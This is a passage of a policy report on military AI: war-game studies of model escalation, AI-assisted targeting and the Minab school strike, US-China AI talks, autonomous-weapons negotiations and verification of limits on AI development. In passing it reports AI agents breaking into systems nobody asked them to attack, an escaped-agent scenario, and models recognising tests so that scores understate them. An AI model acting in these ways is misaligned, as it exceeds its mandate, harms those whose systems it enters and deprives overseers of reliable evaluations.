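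None of the three studies gave people the same task as the models, so they cannot show whether the models are more warlike than people would be under the same rules. People might also launch in Touchent's game, where launching guarantees victory and the prompt mentions no victims. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with people, but they used older models and included no nuclear options.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of nuclear use, so a model would influence decisions as an adviser, through the options and assessments it gives officials. A president might ignore a reckless recommendation, or might take it more seriously because it seems objective. The three studies measured what models recommend. We would need experiments with human decision-makers to learn how those recommendations affect decisions.

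A fixed list of options can also hide what a model would otherwise advise. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

The experiments are most useful as warnings about testing. A military that tested GPT-5.2 only in Payne's open-ended games would have judged it too passive and learned nothing about how the model behaved with a deadline, which real crises often have.

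### AI in the war on Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 provides evidence from actual use of how AI affects targeting once leaders have chosen to fight, but not of whether AI would push them into a war.

With Maven's help, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor. The first day's rate was about one target every 86 seconds. Many officers shared the work, and they had drawn up part of the target list long before the war. Even so, Feldstein thinks operators had far too little time to check that each target was legitimate.

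Faster decisions can produce more mistakes in total even if each decision is more likely to be right. Suppose a staff approves 50 targets a day and gets 3 percent of them wrong, which makes one or two errors a day. If software lets the same staff approve 1,000 targets a day and cuts the error rate to 1 percent, the staff will make ten errors a day.

The speed has not brought a clear victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets, and in late November Iran was still striking American forces in the region. Feldstein says leaders have confused the pace and scale of strikes with military success.

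The US government said in a lawsuit that it had also used Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, to enable strikes on Iran, as Akram-Boshar (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*. How much Grok contributed is unclear.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 children, and a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children. President Trump said Iran was responsible. But the investigative group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and ProPublica reports that the United States was the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Cooper conceded in May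 that the Pentagon's own inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. As of late November, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

Most accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. The school stood within a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images showed new walls and a new separate entrance, but the military's record of the site did not include them. An internet search would have revealed the school.

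Accounts differ on AI's role in the strike. In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that human analysts were to blame. They said the compound would have been on a list that analysts had built over decades, and that the military used AI mainly to find moving or unknown targets. In September, however, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly named reliance on Palantir's system as a contributing cause, along with old intelligence and cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm. That finding is weaker than the headline suggests. Bloomberg then reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general,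 said he believed a human had made the final decision.

These accounts could all be true. Analysts may have failed to update the record, Maven may have turned it into a recommendation, and an officer may have approved the strike without checking it again. In that case AI may have helped the error get through by making an old record look like a current target, but it did not create the error. Only the Pentagon's full findings could settle how much the software mattered.

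The United States has made similar mistakes before. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up such errors if it merely copies what the military already does.

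AI might also have prevented the strike. According to The Decoder, an automated check against a public service such as Google Maps could have flagged the school for human review. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Such checks will save lives only if someone has time to act on the warnings. Lewis adds that militaries don't get tools that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

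## Rules and channels for the military use of AI

After the strike on the school in Minab, US Central Command tightened its own targeting procedures. It could loosen them again, and no international court or police force could stop it. Any promise between the United States and China about military AI has the same weakness, so it has to work without outside enforcement.

### How a norm can restrain a state

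A norm holds when governments expect to lose more than they gain by breaking it. One risk is retaliation. Britain and Germany both stockpiled poison gas during the Second World War, but neither used it against the other, largely because each expected the other to respond with gas. Allies may also refuse bases or intelligence to a government that breaks its word.

Some of the pressure comes from inside the state. In 2012 the Pentagon issued a directive telling weapon designers to leave people "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive gave American officers and military lawyers a rule to cite against a careless design. Such rules work less well in China, where courts and newspapers cannot challenge the armed forces, and in any country they work only until a minister changes them.

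None of these consequences will restrain a government that expects nobody to notice. Suppose a state gains 2 units of benefit by breaking a rule and loses 5 if others find out. If its government only weighs gains against losses, it will comply only if it thinks the chance of discovery is at least 40 percent.

Norms are also easier to keep when they forbid something that armies don't badly want. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons with especially cruel or indiscriminate effects, banned lasers designed to blind people. Few armies depended on such lasers, so the parties gave up little by banning them.

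States can write their expectations down in several forms, which differ in what they demand and in how anyone would learn of a breach.

| | What it asks of a state | How a rival would notice a breach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-building measure | To share information or answer a call | The notice never comes, or nobody picks up | US–China incident channel, 2026 |
| Political pledge | To do or avoid something, without a legal duty | Spies, leaks or visible results | US–China statement on nuclear decisions, 2024 |
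| Treaty | To accept a legal duty | Inspections, if the treaty provides for them | Ban on blinding lasers, 1995 |

A treaty is not always easier to check than a pledge. The laser ban, for example, has no inspectors. A pledge can also fail because nobody can prove a breach, as happened after the United States and China promised in 2015 not to steal trade secrets through hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to their companies. In *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, calls that promise short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

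### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Washington sent officials from the National Security Council and the State Department and treated the talks as a specialized channel for managing risk, while Beijing seemed to treat them partly as a way to steady the whole relationship.

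That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's written account of their meeting. This commitment covers only the final decision, so a government could keep it and still let AI interpret the radar warning, draft the options and recommend one to the president.

Official talks on AI safety then stopped for about two years. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state actors, and expected discussions on it to begin within four to eight weeks. But *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*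 (Chen, 2026) describes the talks planned for September as the first devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office.

*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that, before those talks, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that they could become another attempt to contain China's rise. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security.

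In public that week, however, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, on the morning of his summit with Xi in Washington, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). He said China held the same position. Hours later, Xi stood next to him and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) interprets this as a gap between the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy.

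The summit's written results were modest. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical statements, which announce a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a meeting due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses Trump's term, "super intelligence," and the Chinese text uses "AI," although the White House said both sides had agreed to use his term. China's foreign ministry also said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

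The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

The most ambitious promise came a day later, in a television interview. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that a person should always have a part in "any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

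The wording matters because a gun that automatically shoots down rockets aimed at a base would break a rule about "any military decisions" but not one about "major military actions". Neither version specifies the person's role. If David Petraeus is right that a human made the final decision at Minab, the strike on the school would have complied with both. Bessent's version still has some use, since it would forbid a fully automatic first strike and gives officials on both sides a statement they can cite to each other. But the wording is Bessent's, so Beijing could deny ever agreeing to it.

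### What an incident channel would do

A week before the September summit, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries "aren't ready to slow down but they still have plenty to talk about". The channel fits that description. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that it would not restrain innovation or change the balance of power, and that it has no enforcement or verification. She therefore judges it not as arms control but as a confidence-building measure, which can reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation.

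Others want more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants to use them to limit AI development itself. The analyst Paul Triolo hopes for agreed red lines on matters such as cyber operations and autonomous military escalation. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* considers both aims too ambitious for the next phase.

The U.S. and Chinese governments have not announced what would trigger a message. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough or what each side would tell the other. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or falls into the wrong hands, and so endangers life or property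 in a way that needs an urgent, large-scale response. Their examples include criminals stealing a frontier model's weights and a compromised system attacking infrastructure in several countries. They exclude a model that slowly gets worse, and would handle hostile acts by states through other channels.

That last exclusion is hard to apply in the first hours of an incident, when the victim may not know whether a state is responsible. The threshold may also be too high. OpenAI's agents got into an Australian Medicare portal in the summer of 2026 without causing a large-scale emergency, so a similar break-in at a Chinese agency might not qualify, even though Beijing would want to know that nobody in Washington had ordered it. Karson and Koh's proposal for regular exchanges outside emergencies could cover such cases.

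A government also can't warn another about an incident it hasn't heard about. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* lists domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which gives them about 72 hours. A company could obey the New York law and still tell officials too late to warn China. Karson and Koh admit that reporting systems are underdeveloped in both countries, but they would still set up the channel because negotiating it will take time.

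They would limit messages to technical facts and leave out accusations and intelligence. For an escaped agent, a useful message might say when it escaped, which addresses it is operating from, what it is trying to do and how to block it. The two sides would need a standard form and shared definitions. Xi and American officials both speak of "control" and "security", but Kimmel warns that such words may mean protecting users in one country and protecting national industry in the other.

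### Why a rival would believe the message

A state that had attacked on purpose could use the channel to claim the attack was an accident. Its rival would have as little reason to believe this claim as to believe the bluffs Fearon describes.

A government's message that an AI attack was an accident is more credible if it includes something a deliberate attacker would not want to give away. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company, and Beijing at first sees a 20 percent chance that Washington ordered it. Beijing also thinks Washington would report a real accident 90 percent of the time and would claim a deliberate attack was an accident 50 percent of the time. A message claiming an accident then lowers Beijing's estimate only to 12 percent. If the message must include a working method for shutting the agent down, a deliberate attacker might send it only 5 percent of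 the time, and the estimate falls to about 1 percent.

In the same example, if no message comes, Beijing's suspicion instead rises from 20 to 70 percent, because Beijing would have expected a message after an accident. A channel that officials neglect could therefore be worse than no channel.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow shows that such a link can carry messages quickly but can't ensure that they are honest. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive, so in 1963 the governments set up a direct teletype line. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and American aircraft flew toward it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the planes were only going to investigate, and Soviet forces in the area could check his claim by watching them. In 1979, by contrast,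 President Carter used the line to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited Soviet troops in. Carter said publicly that this was false.

The lines between Washington and Beijing have often failed at an earlier stage, because nobody answered. This happened after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese jet near Hainan in 2001. In 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Karson and Koh report that this line requires 48 hours' notice in any case.

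Beijing has also used communication as a bargaining tool. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended several military dialogues and talks on climate change. Some Chinese strategists have argued that crisis lines make American forces bolder near China, much as a seat belt might encourage a reckless driver. On that view, China has a reason to leave calls unanswered, and better equipment won't change that.

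Karson and Koh would have civilians run the AI channel because political quarrels tend to disrupt military contacts first. They suggest the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry, with help from agencies that understand AI. One such agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China, might pass a warning to technical staff without first going through the political leadership. But a civilian channel would be of limited use if a drone crossed a border. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would handle such cases through adapted versions of the existing defense communication lines.

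More broadly, they propose a standing dialogue modeled on the two militaries' talks on safety at sea. Officials would agree on definitions and notification procedures beforehand, exchange information routinely and review each incident afterward. This would give them practice using the channel before a crisis, but it would not oblige anyone to answer during one.

For now, trade negotiators do much of the coordinating, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. Their contacts are unusually frequent and stable. But either side could trade safety for something else, such as access to chips or lower tariffs, so Thorbecke wants the talks kept separate from the economic contest.

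Experience has made former negotiators cautious. Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six participants in unofficial talks on AI safety to rate twelve possible topics. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials saw a better than even chance of progress on only two topics, nuclear risk and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. The sample is very small and includes no former Chinese officials, but the former officials' doubts match the record of unanswered calls.

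### The negotiations on autonomous weapons

Most other countries have not taken part in these talks. They have worked through the UN, mainly on rules for autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention.

The 128 parties to the CCW have discussed such weapons for more than ten years. In 2023 they told a group of governmental experts to draft, by consensus, elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", leaving open whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair produced a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states shared this view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

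The question came up for decision in Geneva in November 2026, at the conference held every five years to review the convention. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, counts some governments as supporters that were only open to negotiating. But the convention works by consensus, so a few states can block a protocol that the rest support. The legal news service Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons.

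The delegates agreed on a mandate for experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. Governments will then decide whether to make it binding. This goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, because the group will now write a full text instead of its elements. The presiding Swiss ambassador called it a "significant step forward". Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, considers the result more modest, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

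The majority has been much larger in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2023 the Assembly voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, for a resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons. A year later it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations in New York. The United States voted in favor both times and Russia voted against. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee backed another resolution by 156 to 5, but this time the United States joined Russia in voting against it. The resolutions show how many governments want rules, but they aren't binding, so they can't make the states whose weapons matter most accept any.

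The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover military uses of AI beyond weapons, including software for intelligence and planning, and ask only for voluntary commitments. Even so, support from the major powers has declined. At the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, both the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries backed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defense minister, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma over limits on military AI.

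### Objections to binding rules

Critics of a treaty on autonomous weapons often object first that its central phrase is vague. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) calls on states to preserve "meaningful human control", which could describe an officer who studies a target for an hour or one who presses a button every 86 seconds. Definitions of the weapons also vary. In 2018 China proposed a definition that covered only weapons nobody could switch off once they had started. Almost no army would want such a weapon, so a ban using that definition would change very little.

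Negotiators can replace the vague phrase with limits that are easier to apply. The ICRC has proposed forbidding autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest by type of target, area and duration. Under such a rule, an officer could release a drone to look for tanks for twenty minutes over two square kilometers he had just checked for civilians, but not for a day across a province.

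Checking compliance is harder. The same drone can fly with or without a human choosing its targets, and a software update can switch it from one mode to the other overnight, so inspecting the aircraft would reveal little. Investigators can often identify a weapon after a strike, as Bellingcat did with the Tomahawk at Minab, but they can't tell from the wreckage who or what selected the target. A treaty could require armies to keep records of each decision, which would help an honest government investigate its own mistakes. But outsiders would still depend on that government to release the records, as they do with the Pentagon's findings on Minab. By the arithmetic of the earlier example, a rule whose breaches have only a 10 percent chance of discovery would not restrain a government that cared only about what it stood to gain or lose.

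Armies at war have the strongest reason to refuse a treaty limiting autonomous weapons. When an enemy jams a drone's radio link, its operator loses control, so a drone that finds its own target may be the only kind that works. Both sides in Ukraine already use such drones, and a country with fewer soldiers than its neighbor may see them as essential to its survival. Supporters of a treaty can answer that limits on attacking people would still let armies use autonomous weapons against tanks and missiles, although many of the targets in a trench war are people.

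A majority of states has gone ahead without the major powers before. In 1997 a group of states, tired of needing consensus in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), wrote their own treaty banning antipersonnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet the treaty led to the destruction of tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and the United States largely stopped using them. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states began to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian invasion and wanted to be able to use mines again.

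## Agreements to limit how fast AI is developed

Since 2025, scientists, campaigners and the heads of AI companies have proposed agreements that would limit AI development itself. Rules on landmines or autonomous weapons limit what armies may use, but they don't stop laboratories from building more capable AI.

### What the proposals would forbid

In October 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Strong public support seems far off in the United States. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October 2026 poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly.

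Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. Their treaty would cap the computation used to train a model at 10^24 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, but people could keep using existing models. The United States and China would lead it and press other countries to join, with sanctions if necessary. It would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

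The cap is low. DeepSeek's R1, which came out in early 2025, took about four times as many operations to train.

A red line forbids a particular act or ability, however little compute it takes. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed a Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. One possible red line is AI control of nuclear weapons. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Some red lines could be permanent, while work stopped at a warning sign could resume once the developer had fixed the problem.

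The leading companies would rather slow AI development than stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: AI now does much of the work of building the next AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposes that companies first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic has already agreed to do. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and a speed limit, with governments helping where the law prevents such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, especially China.

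OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggests in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers measure progress in the same way and promise not to pass certain "common limits" until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible condition for passing a limit is having a replacement for today's practice of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

The US government has not gone as far. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

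### How inspectors would check a limit

A state that keeps to a limit needs to know that its rival does too. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' work into checking that declared data centers do only what their owners claim and checking that there are no undeclared ones.

Each government would first list its data centers and the chips in them. Inspectors could count the chips and compare the totals with production records, which is feasible because few factories make advanced chips. The MIRI draft would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site.

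Inspectors would then monitor what the chips do. The chips could keep logs, devices on the cables could record the data passing between them, and meters could measure their power use. Inspectors could check the meter readings against the amount of computation an operator declares. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 of them can perform about 10^25 in a month. An operator that declares only 6 × 10^24, while the meters show every chip busy all month, would have to explain the other 4 × 10^24, enough for four training runs at the MIRI limit.

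Inspectors could check a large training run by repeating parts of it on computers that both sides trust and seeing whether the results match. If an operator had falsified 1 percent of the steps, repeating 300 randomly chosen steps would expose the fraud 95 percent of the time.

None of these measures would reveal an undeclared data center. To find one, governments would depend on tips from people who know about it and on their own spies.

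| Method | What it would catch | What it would miss | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring data centers | Chips missing from a declared site | Undeclared sites | Where to aim an attack |
| Monitoring chips | Undeclared work at a known site | Forbidden work disguised as permitted work | What the chips run, and perhaps the models and data |
| Repeating parts of a training run | False records | Code and data designed to fool the test | Training methods |
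| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects of any kind | Projects with a small, loyal staff | Other secrets the witnesses know |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, chip purchases and unusual power use | Well-concealed projects | The spies' methods, if the accuser publishes its evidence |

An AI developer may want to hide much of what an inspection finds, even from competitors in its own country. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR unusual access to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version because it might help other developers. The US government is therefore unlikely to let a Chinese inspector see such evidence.

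Baker and colleagues propose equipment that both governments have examined and that reports only whether a site is complying. Parts of this technology do not exist yet, and nobody has tested it against a determined state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. Interviews, whistleblower programs and spying need less preparation, so an agreement signed soon would have to rely mostly on them.

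Combining detection methods helps more if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each method has a 30 percent chance of exposing a secret project. Three independent methods would expose it 66 percent of the time, and six would expose it 88 percent of the time. In practice the methods might not be independent, since one security service could both silence witnesses and tamper with meters. More methods also mean more false alarms. If each of the six raised a false alarm about an honest state in 5 percent of years, that state would face an accusation about one year in four.

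### Whether a cap on compute would last

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Most outsiders had guessed that the models took more compute to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, notes that the figure includes the later stages of training and calls it bad news for agreements that depend on tracking compute. A reply points out that the largest Claude models may still have used more than 10^26 operations.

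The disclosure is worst for caps near 10^26 operations, the threshold California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model. Such a cap would have allowed most of the year's Claude models. It would also be hard to check from a distance. At the speed assumed above, the 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger could perform 10^26 operations in about 36 days. Satellite-based estimates of that site's capacity differ by as much as 105,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10^26 operations in four weeks.

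The MIRI cap is a hundred times lower and would still forbid a model trained with close to 10^26 operations. But a lower cap is easier to break in secret. A run of 10^24 operations takes 1,000 H100s about a month. With cooling, they would draw roughly 1.4 megawatts, little enough to conceal in an ordinary factory.

Any fixed cap on training compute also weakens as training becomes more efficient. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about 13-fold a year. If the training compute required fell at the same rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would fit under MIRI's cap of 10^24 in less than two years. In three years, the requirement would shrink about 2,200-fold. A model that takes 10^24 operations today would then take about 4.6 × 10^20, which the 16 H100s that MIRI would leave unmonitored could perform in under a day.

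This calculation assumes that training requirements fall as fast as the cost of use. Epoch AI's example is the cost of answering a question on a science test, which can also fall because chips get cheaper or because a small model has learned from a large one. The calculation also assumes that the trend continues for three years and that the treaty doesn't slow it. If training requirements fell only threefold a year, they would shrink 27-fold in three years, and today's 10^26 capability would take more than four years to fit under the cap.

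Scher and colleagues expect some of this erosion. Their treaty would let governments lower the thresholds and would ban research on better training methods. That ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because researchers can devise a more efficient algorithm without a data center and may need only a small one to test it. A cap on compute could still delay advances in capability by a few years, but it can't stop them unless it is constantly revised.

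### Measuring what models can do

Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, or pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike a count of operations, this measure reflects better algorithms as well as more computing.

However, companies cannot directly compare their models' average losses. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces, called tokens, than OpenAI's do. Suppose one model splits a page into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.7 per token, and another splits it into 1,400 with an average loss of 0.5. Both have a total loss of 700, so they predict the page equally well, even though the second has a lower average. Companies could instead compare total loss on the same text.

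A deeper problem is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, used to make this point. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

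| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. It might also have pushed companies toward heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be less safe. He would combine a score for finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds a measure of how compute is divided among uses.

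Limits on capability forbid what people fear, but they are harder to apply in advance. A government can estimate a training run's compute before it starts, but nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, so a low score may not mean that a model is weak. The tests must also cover systems that a company keeps to itself, which an outside tester would miss. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's charts included three unreleased models, the newest of which scored far above anything the company had released.

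Compute and capability limits therefore work better together. Inspectors could use a count of operations to choose which training runs to examine, and the developer's permission to continue could depend on tests during and after training. Amodei has also proposed making companies wait a set number of days before using a new internal model for AI research. Faisal reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks. A rival government could verify such a delay only with access to the company.

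### The comparison with nuclear arms control

Nuclear treaties limited objects that inspectors could count and measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned only the SS-20. The two missiles looked alike from the outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Experts on both sides could repeat the measurement and get the same answer.

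Inspectors can use neutron detectors to check for nuclear material, but they have no equivalent tool for AI. Researchers can study the inside of a model, but their methods can't yet prove to a skeptical rival that the model lacks a dangerous ability or won't escalate a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz also cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's point that AI changes faster than diplomats can negotiate.

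Chips fit the nuclear comparison better than AI models do. Like enriched uranium, they are physical, expensive and hard to make, so governments can track them. But the number of chips needed for a given AI system keeps falling, while a bomb still needs kilograms of uranium or plutonium, as it did in 1945.

Biological weapons may be the closer parallel to AI. The 1972 convention that bans them has no formal inspection system, despite decades of negotiation. Laboratories around the world, many of them private, develop medicine with techniques that could also be used to make weapons. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to verify.

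They conclude that arms control is not ready for military AI and that AI researchers must take a leading role in preparing it, above all by developing ways to verify compliance. In the meantime, they favor human oversight and confidence-building measures. They also suggest studying a limit on compute for military systems only. They present the link between compute and military danger as a hypothesis to test. Even if the link holds, the proposal has a large gap, because a government could train a model for civilian use and then give it to the army.

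Good verification doesn't guarantee that a treaty survives, either. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

### Cheating, frozen leads and lost benefits

A secret project would matter more under a ban than it does now. In today's race, a project with 1,000 chips would fall too far behind to catch up. If everyone else had stopped, it might take the lead, and efficiency gains would let it do more with those chips each year. Supporters of a treaty reply that inspectors can make cheating too risky to be worthwhile without catching every violation, and that a cheater would need time to turn a hidden project into a usable advantage. This reply is fairly strong while dangerous systems need tens of thousands of chips. It gets weaker as that number falls, which is why Scher and colleagues want governments to start tracking chips soon.

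A ban that left out some countries would fail gradually, as those countries caught up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next competitor might need a couple of years. Scher and colleagues think the two powers together could bring almost everyone else into the ban or restrain them.

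China's own objection is that a limit might make the American lead permanent. The Soviet Union may have had a similar worry about the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works on what AI policy can learn from nuclear history, and one of them attributes the plan's failure to a Soviet belief that it would make American dominance permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded later, once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.
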